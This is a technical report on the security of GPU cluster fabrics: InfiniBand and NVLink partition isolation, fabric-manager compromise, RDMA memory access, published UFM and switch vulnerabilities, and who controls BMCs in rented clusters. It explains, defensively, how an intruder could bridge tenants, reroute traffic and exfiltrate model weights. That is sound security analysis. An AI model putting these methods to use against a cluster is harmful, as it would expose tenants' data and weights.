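Outsiders have only recently been able to study this easily. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) criticised a "notable lack of public documentation" from NVIDIA on these keys in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* in March 2025. The security guide that NVIDIA (2025) now publishes is dated May 2025.

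### Two tenants on one InfiniBand fabric

A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 are the partition number, and the top bit is 1 for a full member of the partition and 0 for a limited member. When a packet arrives, the receiving adapter compares the packet's P_Key with the entries in its own table. Two P_Keys match if they have the same partition number and at least one has a top bit of 1. Two limited members of a partition therefore can't communicate with each other.

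Every device also belongs to a default partition, which lets the subnet manager reach it. NVIDIA recommends making the management servers full members of this partition and everything else limited members.

Suppose tenant A rents servers A1 and A2, tenant B rents B1 and B2, and each server has one InfiniBand adapter. The operator assigns tenant A to partition 5 and tenant B to partition 6.

| Endpoint | Default partition | Partition 5 | Partition 6 |
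|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet manager | Full | – | – |
| A1 and A2 | Limited | Full | – |
| B1 and B2 | Limited | – | Full |

A1 can communicate with A2, and B1 can communicate with B2. All four can communicate with the subnet manager. A1 and B1 share only the default partition, in which both are limited members, so neither accepts the other's packets.

Now suppose that someone who controls the subnet manager adds A1 to partition 6. The subnet manager writes one more P_Key into A1's adapter, and into the neighbouring switch port if that port also checks P_Keys. The results are:

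| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Can talk | Can talk |
| A1 and B1, or A1 and B2 | Can't talk | Can talk |
| A2 and B1, or A2 and B2 | Can't talk | Can't talk |

Nothing has changed on B's servers. Their adapters still check every packet, but packets from A1 now carry a valid P_Key. Limited membership would be enough for A1, because B1 and B2 are full members and can exchange packets with limited ones.

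An attacker could go further and make A1 a full member of the default partition by changing a single bit. A1 could then talk to every endpoint on the fabric, since all the others are at least limited members.

Tenant A can't normally make either change from A1, even with full rights on the host. Software on the host can choose only from the P_Keys already in the adapter's table, and changing the table requires the M_Key.

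### How NVLink partitions work

NVLink now works in much the same way. According to an NVIDIA guide first published in 2019 and since updated for newer servers, the company's fourth-generation NVLink switches share parts of their design with its InfiniBand switches. On servers with these switches, such as the B200 and B300, a modified InfiniBand subnet manager called NVLSM writes the switches' routing tables, while NVIDIA Fabric Manager sets up routing on the GPUs and handles partitions. On older servers, Fabric Manager also configures the switches.

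In GB200 racks, the NVLink software associates each GPU with a P_Key, and only GPUs with the same P_Key can communicate (NVIDIA, 2025).

Who controls the NVLink manager depends on where it runs:

| What the tenant rents | Where the NVLink manager usually runs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole eight-GPU server, bare-metal | On the host | The tenant |
| A virtual machine with some of a server's GPUs | On the host beneath the virtual machines, or in a service virtual machine | The operator |
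| Part of a GB200 rack | On a switch tray | The operator |

A service virtual machine is a small virtual machine that the operator keeps for management. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)* describes one with direct access to the NVLink switches, while tenants' virtual machines can access only their GPUs.

On an eight-GPU server, the operator must choose from a fixed set of partitions. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found 15 on a B300 server: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two, and eight with one. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. When they gave two tenants two GPUs each and ran them side by side, each tenant saw only its own GPUs.

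A GB200 rack is more flexible, because the operator can put almost any set of GPUs in a partition. The NMX Controller, which combines NVIDIA Fabric Manager with NVLSM, sets up the partitions. The rack starts with all its GPUs in one partition, which an operator with several tenants has to replace with separate ones.

Suppose tenants A and B each rent half of a GB200 rack, or 36 GPUs. Someone who controls the NMX Controller wants to connect one of A's compute trays to B's GPUs. A GPU can belong to only one NVLink partition at a time, so they have to remove the tray's four GPUs from A's partition before adding them to B's. The four GPUs then have an NVLink path to all 36 of B's GPUs, but no longer to A's other 32.

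NVIDIA recommends resetting a GPU whenever it joins a partition. The reset clears the GPU's memory and any old routes. If an operator skips it when a GPU passes between tenants, the new tenant might find the previous tenant's data.

It isn't clear whether B would notice the extra tray. The tenant's tools show the partition ID of its own GPUs, which wouldn't change. The tools that list every GPU in a partition are for the administrator. NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running work, but its partition guide describes programs that keep running as new trays join the default partition.

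A cruder method is to change two settings and restart the NVLink manager. This deletes the tenants' partitions and puts all the GPUs back into a single partition.

### Mapping, disrupting and rerouting

A fabric manager needs an accurate map of the cluster, and anyone who controls the manager can read that map. On InfiniBand, the map covers every device, link and route. On NVLink, it gives each GPU's rack, slot and health. Both maps also show which machines share a partition, so an intruder can work out how large each tenant's cluster is. The map doesn't show which machines hold valuable model weights, but partition names may help an intruder find them. NVIDIA suggests giving each NVLink partition a name that administrators can match to an entry in their own database, and some operators may use the customer's name.

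Disrupting the cluster is the easiest attack. An intruder could disable a port, remove a server from its partition or write routes that lead nowhere. Any of these could halt a training run, just as restarting a single server through its BMC can. Changing the congestion settings could slow the cluster without stopping it, which might take longer to diagnose. Someone who controlled in-network aggregation could presumably also corrupt the combined results and therefore the model being trained.

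Stopping the manager does less damage. If the NVLink manager in a GB200 rack crashes, running programs continue, and the manager restores the partitions when it restarts. However, rebooting the switch tray it runs on aborts those programs.

Losing NVLink can make a job too slow to be useful, even if it keeps running. In Yin and Wang's test, two GPUs in a confidential virtual machine exchanged 510 gigabytes per second over NVLink. With NVLink disabled, the software fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 megabytes per second.

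Because the subnet manager writes the forwarding tables, an intruder who controls it can also reroute traffic. To read or tamper with that traffic, the intruder also needs a device on the new route that can copy or change packets, such as a switch they control.

With such a device, they could read sensitive data and alter passing packets, because InfiniBand doesn't encrypt the data it carries. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues describe this risk and propose a way to add encryption. If the packets contained program code on its way to another machine's memory, an eavesdropper could insert their own code. NVLink may be better protected. In Yin and Wang's test, the GPU driver reported that it was using NVLink encryption, although this was in confidential computing mode, which many tenants don't use.

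### Does joining a partition expose another machine's memory?

InfiniBand is fast largely because of remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's adapter read or write another machine's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Oracle notes that this works for GPU memory as well as host memory. An attacker who could use RDMA against a tenant's server might therefore copy model weights directly from its GPUs without going through the server's operating system.

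In the example with two tenants, A1 has joined B's partition. To read memory on B1, it still needs:

- **A connection.** Software on B1 has to accept one from A1.
- **An R_Key.** When a program on B1 opens a region of its memory to other machines, the region gets an R_Key, which every remote request has to include.
- **An address.** The request also has to state where in memory to read.

B1's adapter checks the R_Key in hardware, and NVIDIA says that even an attacker with full rights on the host can't turn this check off. The adapter also ties each R_Key to a group of connections, called a protection domain, and drops any request that arrives on a connection outside that group. B's servers exchange R_Keys among themselves, so the subnet manager doesn't have a copy.

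Joining the partition is therefore not enough to read B1's memory, but it removes the outermost barrier, and researchers have found weaknesses in the remaining ones.

Attackers may be able to guess the keys to RDMA memory regions. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) points out that most storage systems built on RDMA open a few very large regions. This makes the keys easier to guess, and a correct guess gives access to a great deal of data.

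*NeVerMore* (2022) found a similar problem in the software that sets up RDMA connections for network storage. The software derived its secret connection keys from a single random number chosen at startup, so someone who learned one recent key could work out others. It also sent all the connection's parameters unencrypted. A safer design would generate each key independently and encrypt the exchange.

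RDMA requests carry their R_Keys, so an eavesdropper may not need to guess them. Someone who controls the subnet manager and has a device that can copy packets could reroute B's traffic through that device, collect the keys and addresses, and then try to use them from A1.

What an attacker can do with a stolen key depends on the tenant's software. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), anyone with a valid key and an address can read or write remote memory without any software check. According to NVIDIA, the request must also arrive on a connection in the right protection domain. Both descriptions can be true if the software puts all its connections in one domain, which the storage paper lists as a risk. If B's software keeps a separate domain for each peer, a stolen key shouldn't work on a new connection from A1.

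Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, give the strongest evidence that these barriers can fail. They found attacks that gave unauthorised access to memory, and concluded that InfiniBand's protections were insufficient both against attackers inside the network and against those on an ordinary host. But this research predates current GPU servers such as the GB200, and nobody seems to have publicly shown the same attacks extracting model weights from a modern cluster.

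There may also be a much simpler way in, because tenants often treat their partition as a private network, and some of their programs may accept connections from any machine inside it without a password. If a program on B1 did that, it might give A1 a valid R_Key as part of an ordinary connection. A tenant can prevent this by requiring a login between its own servers, even on a network the operator describes as isolated.

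### Sharing GPU memory over NVLink

For GPUs on different hosts to share memory over NVLink, both hosts must also run IMEX, an NVIDIA service that exports and imports GPU memory between them. NVIDIA explains that IMEX runs in the operating system of every compute tray, so on a bare-metal rental the tenant controls it, not the operator.

Each host's copy of IMEX has a list of the network addresses of the hosts that may take part. NVIDIA's *Deployment Models* says that the copies compare their lists when they start and fail if the lists differ. They make this comparison over the hosts' ordinary network, not over NVLink. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* says that channels separate users within the group. If a program doesn't have access to a channel, its requests to share memory fail.

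If an intruder moved one of A's trays into B's NVLink partition, B's hosts would still not have that tray on their lists. To use IMEX in the normal way, the intruder would also have to reach B's hosts over the ordinary network and get the tray added to those lists.

However, IMEX is software, and NVIDIA describes the partition itself as the hardware boundary between tenants. An attacker with full control of A's tray could try to bypass IMEX there by altering the GPU driver. It is unclear what in B's GPUs would then block a read, and nobody seems to have published a test.

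### How this compares with a BMC

A BMC gives deep control of one server, while a fabric manager gives limited control over every machine on the fabric.

| | BMC | Fabric manager |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One server | Every endpoint on the fabric |
| Restart the host or change what it boots | Yes | No |
| Read the host's drives | Yes, if unencrypted | No |
| Read host or GPU memory | Sometimes, mostly by taking over the host | Only with further keys or the tenant's cooperation |
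| Needs another machine to collect data | Not necessarily | Yes, one on the same fabric |
| What the tenant might notice | Usually a restart | Possibly nothing |

An attacker who controls the fabric manager can get the other machine by renting a server in the same cluster. If they then overcame the remaining barriers, they could transfer a terabyte of weights in about two seconds at the 510 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured. The same transfer would take more than eleven days at the speed Synacktiv reached through a BMC. Storing the terabyte or sending it out of the data center would take longer than two seconds.

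Even with confidential computing, a tenant may still have to trust the fabric manager. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found that a tenant could verify its own virtual machine and GPUs, but not which version of NVIDIA Fabric Manager was running, how the operator had configured it, or where the switches would send the tenant's traffic. They tested data transfers only between pairs of GPUs, but the same limits on verification apply to any tenant whose GPUs share an NVLink fabric.

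Control of a BMC can also lead to control of the fabric. An attacker who took over the BMC of a switch tray or a UFM server could try to use it to compromise the host, as with any other BMC, and take over the fabric manager running there.

In one case, an attacker who controls a BMC can weaken NVLink isolation without access to the fabric manager. On a GB200 compute tray, each pair of GPUs shares a processor. A feature called Extended GPU Memory lets both GPUs use part of that processor's memory through a direct link that bypasses NVLink. If the two GPUs belong to different tenants, both tenants can reach the same memory, even when the NVLink partitions are set up correctly. NVIDIA recommends turning the feature off when tenants share a tray, which administrators do through the BMC's Redfish interface. The attacker could turn it back on. A tenant that rents whole trays doesn't face this problem,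 because both GPUs in each pair are its own.

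## What flaws have been found in fabric management software?

Since late 2024, NVIDIA has disclosed at least six flaws in UFM, its product for managing InfiniBand networks. The two most severe may let someone without an account take over UFM if they can reach its management interface. NVIDIA has also fixed flaws in its switches' operating systems and its BlueField DPUs. Most public information about these flaws comes from NVIDIA's short notices, and nobody seems to have reported an attack that used any of the flaws.

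### Six flaws in UFM

The earliest of the six, CVE-2024-0130, was an authentication flaw, meaning that UFM didn't properly check who was sending a request. According to *CVE-2024-0130 Detail* (2024), in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could exploit it by sending a malformed request through the Ethernet management interface. Administrators use that interface to run UFM, while tenants' data travels over InfiniBand, so a connection to the InfiniBand fabric alone shouldn't have been enough to exploit the flaw. The UAE Cyber Security Council listed the flaw's severity score as 8.8 and warned that an attacker could gain control of the system.

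NVIDIA disclosed the other five on 25 August 2026.

| Flaw | Part of UFM | Design error | What an attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24170 | Web interface | Improper authentication | Network access, and possibly an account | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24169 | Plugin management | Command injection | An account with few rights | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-24167 | User management | Command injection | An administrator account | 6.8 |
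| CVE-2026-24168 | Network diagnostics | Command injection | An administrator account | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-24166 | Session management | Built-in cryptographic key | Local access to the server | 5.1 |

NVIDIA's entry for the most severe of these flaws is inconsistent about whether an attacker needs an account. The description, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) reproduces, refers to an "authenticated user", someone who has logged in, but the severity rating sets the privileges required to "none". CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, shows the same mismatch.

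The score of 8.8 is based on the rating, not the description. If the attacker needed even a basic account, the CVSS formula would give 8.0, as it does for the plugin flaw. Either the description or NVIDIA's rating may be wrong. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, operators are safer assuming that an attacker doesn't need an account.

Three of the flaws allow command injection, which Eclypsium also found in AMI's Redfish code. The plugin flaw is the worst of the three because a user with low privileges could use it to run code and gain more rights, as Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24169* describes.

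The other two command injection flaws require an administrator account. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24167* places one in user management, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24168* (2026) places the other in the interface to IBDiagnet, a tool for diagnosing InfiniBand networks. A UFM administrator can already rearrange the whole fabric, but running commands on the UFM server might also let them read the files that hold the fabric's keys or attack other machines on the management network.

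The last flaw is a cryptographic key built into the software, like the one in Supermicro's BMC firmware. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24166* states that an attacker could use the key to extract information, but doesn't specify what information. The severity score is low because the attack requires local access and is rated as high complexity.

### What "adjacent network" means

NVIDIA rates four of the five August flaws as exploitable from an "adjacent network". In CVSS, this means the attacker must be on the same local network as the target or inside a restricted zone such as a management network. The more serious "network" rating means the attacker could be anywhere with a route to the target, including on the internet.

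For UFM, the "adjacent" rating probably describes where NVIDIA expects operators to put the server. Ordinary web requests can pass from one network to another, so UFM's web interface is only as isolated as the operator makes it. If an operator lets other networks reach it, the "network" rating is more accurate, and the score for CVE-2026-24170 rises from 8.8 to 9.8. In its policy on security notices, NVIDIA warns that its ratings reflect an average across many installations and may not match the risk at a particular site.

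Suppose an operator uses one UFM server for a cluster with ten tenants. If only the operator's administrators can reach the management network, a tenant can't send UFM a malicious request, and an outsider would first have to break into a machine on that network, perhaps through its BMC. But if a mistake in the virtual network settings lets the tenants' hosts reach UFM, any tenant could attack it, as could anyone who had broken into a tenant's server. One careless tenant could then put the other nine at risk, even though the software and its published severity score are the same in both cases.

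### NVOS and Cumulus Linux

NVIDIA's InfiniBand and NVLink switches run an operating system called NVOS, and its Ethernet switches run Cumulus Linux. In a GB200 rack, the NVLink manager runs on a switch tray, so someone with full control of that tray's operating system can presumably control the manager too.

In February 2026, NVIDIA fixed three flaws in NVUE, an interface for configuring both systems. All three could be exploited from a low-privilege account. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33179* (2026) describes the first, which could let a user run an unauthorized command and gain more privileges. The other two are command injection flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026) gives one a score of 8.0, the same as the first flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33181* (2026) gives the other 7.3.

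The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates these three flaws higher than NVIDIA does. NVIDIA rated two as attacks from an adjacent network and the third as a local attack that also required some action by another user. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026) shows that its analysts changed all three to "network" because they lacked information to support a narrower rating, and also removed the third flaw's requirement for another user's action. These changes raise all three scores to 8.8 under the CVSS formula. The analysts hadn't discovered a new way to attack the switches, so the higher scores aren't evidence that the flaws are worse than NVIDIA thought.

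NVIDIA fixed three more flaws on 18 August 2026, one in NVOS and two in Cumulus Linux. The NVOS flaw involves a mode in which administrators log in with cryptographic keys instead of passwords. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026), an administrator could accidentally enable another way to log in while this mode was on. An attacker might then get in if nobody had changed the default password. Administrators could easily leave it unchanged if they believed password logins were off.

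It can be hard to tell which versions are safe. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists NVOS 25.0.2.4438 as the fix for GB300 systems and 25.0.2.6077 as the fix for a line of InfiniBand switches. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) likewise lists only earlier versions as affected. But Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) gives the affected range as "0.0 to 25.0.2.4438", which could suggest that 25.0.2.4438 itself is vulnerable.

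One of the Cumulus flaws lets an ordinary switch user gain extra privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24183* (2026) lists only version 5.15 as affected, so that release may have introduced the flaw.

The other Cumulus flaw could matter even if tenants can't reach the management network. It is in the code for the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), which devices use to identify themselves to the device at the other end of a cable. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24184* (2026) explains that an attacker without an account could send malformed LLDP messages, overflow the switch's memory and possibly run code on it.

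LLDP messages normally travel over a single link, so "adjacent" here means connected directly to the switch. A tenant's server may well have such a connection through its data port. If the switch accepts LLDP on that port, the tenant could try the attack without access to the management network. An operator could prevent this by turning LLDP off on ports connected to tenants' servers, or by filtering the messages on a DPU. NVIDIA rates the attack as complex, which lowers the score to 7.5.

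INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25526* (2023) describes a milder flaw of this kind in Cumulus. An attacker on an adjacent network could cause a denial of service by sending a specially made packet, but the entry doesn't mention the attacker being able to run code.

As with BMC firmware, other companies sell products that contain this software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HPE security advisory (AV25-567)* (2025) told owners of HPE's M-Series switches to update because those switches run Cumulus. An operator who follows only NVIDIA's notices might not realise that its HPE switches need the update too.

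### The BlueField flaw

In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its BlueField DPUs that might undermine the rules operators use them to enforce on tenants. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) describes how an attacker with local access could use the management interface to change a BlueField's configuration without proper authorization. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7.

"Local access" is ambiguous here because the DPU and the host each have an operating system. It could mean a login on the DPU, which a tenant normally shouldn't have, or a login on the host, which a bare-metal tenant already has. If it means the host, a tenant might be able to change the rules that are supposed to contain it.

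OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) gives a severity rating which indicates that the attacker needs only low privileges and that the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. This rating would fit an attack from the host on the DPU, but it might also fit an attack that starts on the DPU and affects the host.

NVIDIA's ConnectX network cards don't have the separate operating system that a BlueField has. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23262* (2025) describes a ConnectX flaw in almost the same words but gives it a score of 6.3.

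A month later, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that affects both product lines. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025), an attacker with "high privilege access" could run code through the management interface. Its CVSS score is 6.7, partly on the assumption that few attackers have high privileges. But if the flaw requires privileges on the host, every bare-metal tenant already has them, and the score understates the risk in a rented cluster.

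NVIDIA patched more flaws in these cards in July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026).

### Other fabric managers

There don't seem to be any published flaws in Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's software for NVLink switches. This is weak evidence that the software is secure, since few outsiders seem to have studied it.

Other vendors' fabric managers have flaws too. Dell's *DSA-2026-207*, a notice rated critical, covers flaws in third-party components of its SmartFabric Manager, including jsPDF, a library for creating PDF files. Dell's customers therefore depend on its updates to fix code that Dell didn't write. The rating alone doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable code in Dell's product.

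### How much vendor notices reveal

Operators usually have only a one- or two-sentence description and a severity score for a flaw in fabric management software. The evidence about BMCs is much stronger, because researchers have taken the firmware apart, explained the flaws in detail and tested them on real servers.

NVIDIA keeps its notices short because its policy is to publish enough for customers to protect themselves without helping attackers. It gives no technical details beyond its bulletins and related documents, and it doesn't distribute exploit code or share the results of its internal security tests. In the UFM manual, NVIDIA describes the fix for CVE-2024-0130 in one line: "Fixed security issue in Ethernet management interface."

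Government alerts often add little to what the vendor has published. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), issued the day after NVIDIA disclosed the five UFM flaws, lists the affected products only as "multiple versions and models" of UFM. Because such alerts mostly repeat the vendor's notice, matching alerts from several agencies are not independent confirmation of it.

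A notice gives an operator a reason to update and usually names the vulnerable component and the access an attacker needs, but it can't show whether the fix is complete. Supermicro's first fix for its firmware checks looked adequate until Binarly examined it, and outsiders would need to study NVIDIA's fixes in the same way to find any similar problem.

It is also unclear who found most of these flaws. In late August 2026, NVIDIA's public list of people who have reported vulnerabilities had no clear credit for the UFM flaws, the 2026 switch flaws or CVE-2025-23256. One entry is missing the last digit of its CVE number and could refer to one of the UFM flaws. NVIDIA staff may have found the rest, but some may have been found by outside researchers who preferred not to be named.

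Outsiders have examined some of NVIDIA's older switch software. According to the list, Marc Dovero found the 2023 Cumulus flaw, and Cyrille Chatras of the telecoms company Orange found one from 2024. SecurityWeek reported that NVIDIA also published fixes in 2024 for the older switch operating system Mellanox OS and its successor, Onyx.

Testing UFM properly probably requires the software and an InfiniBand network to run it on, and few independent researchers have both. The small number of published flaws therefore doesn't show that fabric managers are safer than BMCs.

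There is also little evidence of attacks. CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2024-0130 (GCVE, 2024) or of CVE-2026-24170, although it rated the technical impact of both as total. When NVIDIA disclosed the BlueField flaw, heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* found no reports of ongoing attacks.

CISA assessed CVE-2024-0130 only three days after the flaw's entry appeared in the US database, so the assessment provides little evidence about what happened later. The AMI login bypass, for comparison, joined the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities three months after its disclosure. According to OpenCVE, CVE-2026-24170 wasn't in the catalogue in late August 2026, but NVIDIA had disclosed it only days earlier. Even a longer absence would prove little, because CISA might never see evidence of an attacker quietly using the flaw on a private management network.

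## Who operates these interfaces in a rented cluster?

In most rented clusters, the operator holds the BMC passwords, runs the fabric managers and installs the firmware. The tenant usually gets an interface to a few of the same functions, such as restarting a server or reading its console, but some neoclouds let tenants log in to BMCs. An AI company that owns its servers does all of this work itself.

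The arrangement determines who can patch flaws like those in AMI's firmware or UFM. It also determines whose employees can, as part of their jobs, do most of what an attacker with the same access could.

### Virtual machines at a hyperscaler

The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, builds its servers around its own add-in cards, which it calls the Nitro System. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the main card, the Nitro Controller, manages every other part of the server, including the firmware. If the server has a BMC, the card has a private connection to it.

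On a server that runs virtual machines, the hypervisor waits for instructions from the Nitro Controller and never contacts it first. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor lacks the networking software to do so, and that AWS would treat an attempt as a sign of a firmware flaw or a possible break-in. On a bare-metal server, the Nitro Controller controls the main board through the BMC and a security chip.

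AWS also states that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to these hosts or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data, and AWS says that even its most privileged employees can't bypass these limits.

But AWS also writes the software that enforces these limits. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how several people review each change before AWS rolls it out gradually. A tenant therefore relies less on individual administrators and more on how well AWS develops and reviews its firmware. In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) supports its claims by citing a 2023 review by NCC Group. That review covered the architecture, so it doesn't show how AWS has set up the servers a particular tenant uses.

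### Bare metal at a neocloud

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, publishes a list of duties for its managed service for Kubernetes, software that schedules programs across many servers. CoreWeave runs the fabrics, repairs the servers and maintains their operating system image and drivers. The customer chooses when to install a new image and which driver version to use. The list has no line for BMCs or firmware, but BMCs presumably count as server hardware. CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle* includes firmware updates among the steps before a server enters service.

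In *CoreWeave*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe how CoreWeave protects its BMCs and isolates tenants. It turns off KCS and the network connection over internal USB, the two channels a host could use to command its own BMC. Each BMC can communicate with CoreWeave's management software but not with other BMCs. A BlueField DPU in every server keeps tenants apart on Ethernet, and separate P_Keys do the same on InfiniBand.

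CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* (2025) confirms the isolated BMC networks and the DPUs but doesn't mention the channels inside the server. The reviewers don't describe testing any of these measures, so they may be repeating what CoreWeave told them.

Nanos and colleagues add that some other neoclouds, which they don't name, give tenants direct access to BMCs. Tenants may want this access so they can reinstall or diagnose a server without waiting for the operator. It also gives them a chance to change firmware that the next tenant will inherit.

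A neocloud can use the NVIDIA Infra Controller instead of writing its own management software. According to NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup*, the software replaces the factory passwords with one password for all the host BMCs at a site and another for all the DPU BMCs. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* also describes the BMC credentials as "per site", but NVIDIA's overview describes them as managed "per device", which may only mean that the software sets the password on each machine in turn. If all the host BMCs at a site do share one password, anyone who learns it and can reach the management network can control all of them.

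The operator also runs UFM and holds its credentials, according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*. A tenant can create partitions and add its own servers to them, but only by sending requests to the Infra Controller. Every 60 seconds by default, the controller compares the partitions in UFM with the ones tenants have requested and corrects any differences, including changes that an administrator made directly in UFM. If an intruder used UFM to add one tenant's server to another tenant's partition, the controller might undo the change within a minute. To make the change last, the intruder would probably have to take over the controller too, or falsify what UFM reports to it.

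Tenants that share a fabric can't easily run their own fabric managers. NVIDIA's *FAQs* explains that UFM and the NVLink controller don't distinguish between tenants, so several controllers configuring the same fabric can interfere with each other. Tenants can open their servers' text consoles only through a service that checks who is currently renting the machine.

Oracle gives its customers more control over firmware. Oracle's *GPU Memory Fabric* lists the firmware version among the preferences a customer can set for the network connecting its GPUs. *GPU Memory Fabric Firmware Pinning* explains how the customer can list the firmware bundles Oracle makes available, choose only from those, and see which bundle each host is running.

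Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* argues that customers are responsible for more of their own security when they rent bare-metal servers than when they rent virtual machines. That is true of the operating system, but a tenant who can't log in to the BMC can't examine or update its firmware, even if nominally responsible for it.

### One tenant in the whole building

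A company that rents an entire data center has no other tenants to keep out, but it still has reasons to isolate its own users from one another. Nanos and colleagues point out that such a company hires and fires interns, and works with consultants, partner companies and academics. These people may all use the same hardware.

Suppose an AI developer rents a building with 2,000 servers. It keeps the weights of an unreleased model on 200 of them and lets visiting researchers use another 50. If every host can reach every BMC, someone who breaks into a researcher's server could try to take over the BMC of a server that holds the weights, restart that server from a disk image and copy its drives. A rule that only separates tenants wouldn't prevent this, because one tenant rents all 2,000 servers. The developer needs rules that separate its own teams, and it may depend on the operator to set them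 up.

Servers also move in and out of the building's clusters. At CoreWeave, repaired machines wait in a queue until a cluster needs them, so a replacement server may have come from another customer's cluster. CoreWeave reinstalls each machine before another tenant can use it.

CoreWeave gives very large customers access to BMCs through a jumpbox, a server that administrators must connect through. An access list on the DPU limits each customer to its own BMCs. This lets the customer deal with some problems itself, but an attacker who steals one of its administrators' accounts may be able to reach the BMCs too. There seems to be no public information on who sets the passwords or whether a customer can lock out CoreWeave's staff.

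### What NVIDIA requires as a tenant

NVIDIA rents GPU clusters as well as selling the hardware for them, and it publishes its requirements for the cloud companies that supply it. NVIDIA (2026) released version 2.4 in September and offers it to the rest of the industry as a reference. These are its main rules for BMCs, firmware and the people who manage them:

- BMCs must support Redfish over an encrypted connection, and the provider must turn IPMI off.
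- BMCs must be on a restricted network, separate from every network that tenants can use. The provider must block direct access from the internet and ordinary office networks, and allow access only through a hardened jumpbox.
- All firmware must carry a cryptographic signature, and servers must verify it when they start. The provider must return the firmware to a known good state between tenants.
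- The provider must install new firmware in stages and stop if a stage fails. It should let the tenant test the firmware on a development cluster first.
- High-risk actions by the provider's staff must involve two authorized people, except in an emergency. NVIDIA doesn't define "high-risk".

The IPMI ban, the jumpbox requirement and the two-person rule weren't in the first version, from February, though it already required a restricted BMC network (NVIDIA, 2026).

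NVIDIA asks for access to each server's console, a way to restart servers through the provider's software, and the firmware versions of servers and NVLink switches. It also wants logs from the BMCs, UFM and the NVLink managers within two minutes. It doesn't ask for BMC passwords. A neocloud that puts BMCs on a network its tenants can reach would seem to break NVIDIA's rules, even if the tenants asked for access.

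The requirements are much less specific about fabric keys. Providers must isolate tenants on every network and rotate cryptographic keys, but the requirements mention neither P_Keys nor M_Keys. NVIDIA covers both in its instructions for operators. Its *InfiniBand Setup* lists the M_Key among the features that operators must turn on at sites with several tenants.

UFM now also has ready-made security profiles. According to an NVIDIA post, the basic profile for shared clusters separates tenants with P_Keys, while a stricter one turns on the full set of management keys and limits how many management packets each machine can send. NVIDIA introduced the profiles partly because it thinks customers underuse InfiniBand's security features. The cloud requirements don't specify which profile a provider should choose, so a tenant would have to ask the provider.

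NVIDIA requires encryption for all traffic between servers, but InfiniBand itself doesn't encrypt traffic. A provider might rely on encryption in the tenant's own software or agree an exception with NVIDIA, but the requirements include no guidance on this.

These are also rules for companies that want NVIDIA's business, and they don't show what providers do in practice. NVIDIA has a test suite for some of the rules, but where it has no clear test, providers grade themselves and NVIDIA reviews the result. Providers must give known exploited vulnerabilities the highest priority, but each service agreement sets its own deadlines for fixing them.

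### Servers the AI company owns

An AI company can also buy its servers and place them in someone else's data center, which supplies space, power and cooling. The company then operates the servers itself and sets up the BMCs. Anyone with the BMC credentials can install firmware, as Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware* illustrates. For a DGX GB200, NVIDIA supplies a matched set of firmware files, and the owner installs them across the rack.

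The owner also runs the fabric managers. NVIDIA recommends its Mission Control software for its DGX systems. Mission Control manages both the servers and NVLink, and NVIDIA intends it for single-tenant clusters.

Owning the servers means that no cloud company's administrators are involved, but the building's staff can still physically reach the machines. There seems to be no public account of how often they can reach the management network, for example when they replace a switch or a cable. The owner also needs its own people to do the work a neocloud would otherwise do.

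Whoever owns or controls the building doesn't necessarily run the machines inside it. Oracle's *Scalable compute* describes a service in which Oracle manages servers on the customer's premises. A feature called Operator Access Control lets the customer oversee and control what Oracle's operators do.

### The four arrangements compared

The table gives a source for each answer. "Nothing public" means that there seems to be no published answer.

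| Arrangement | Who holds BMC credentials | Who runs the fabric manager | Who installs firmware | What the tenant can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines at a hyperscaler | AWS's own card connects to the BMC; nothing public on passwords | The operator, if tenants share a server's GPUs, in OpenNebula's design | The operator, according to AWS | The virtual machine's console, under NVIDIA's requirements; nothing public on BMC records |
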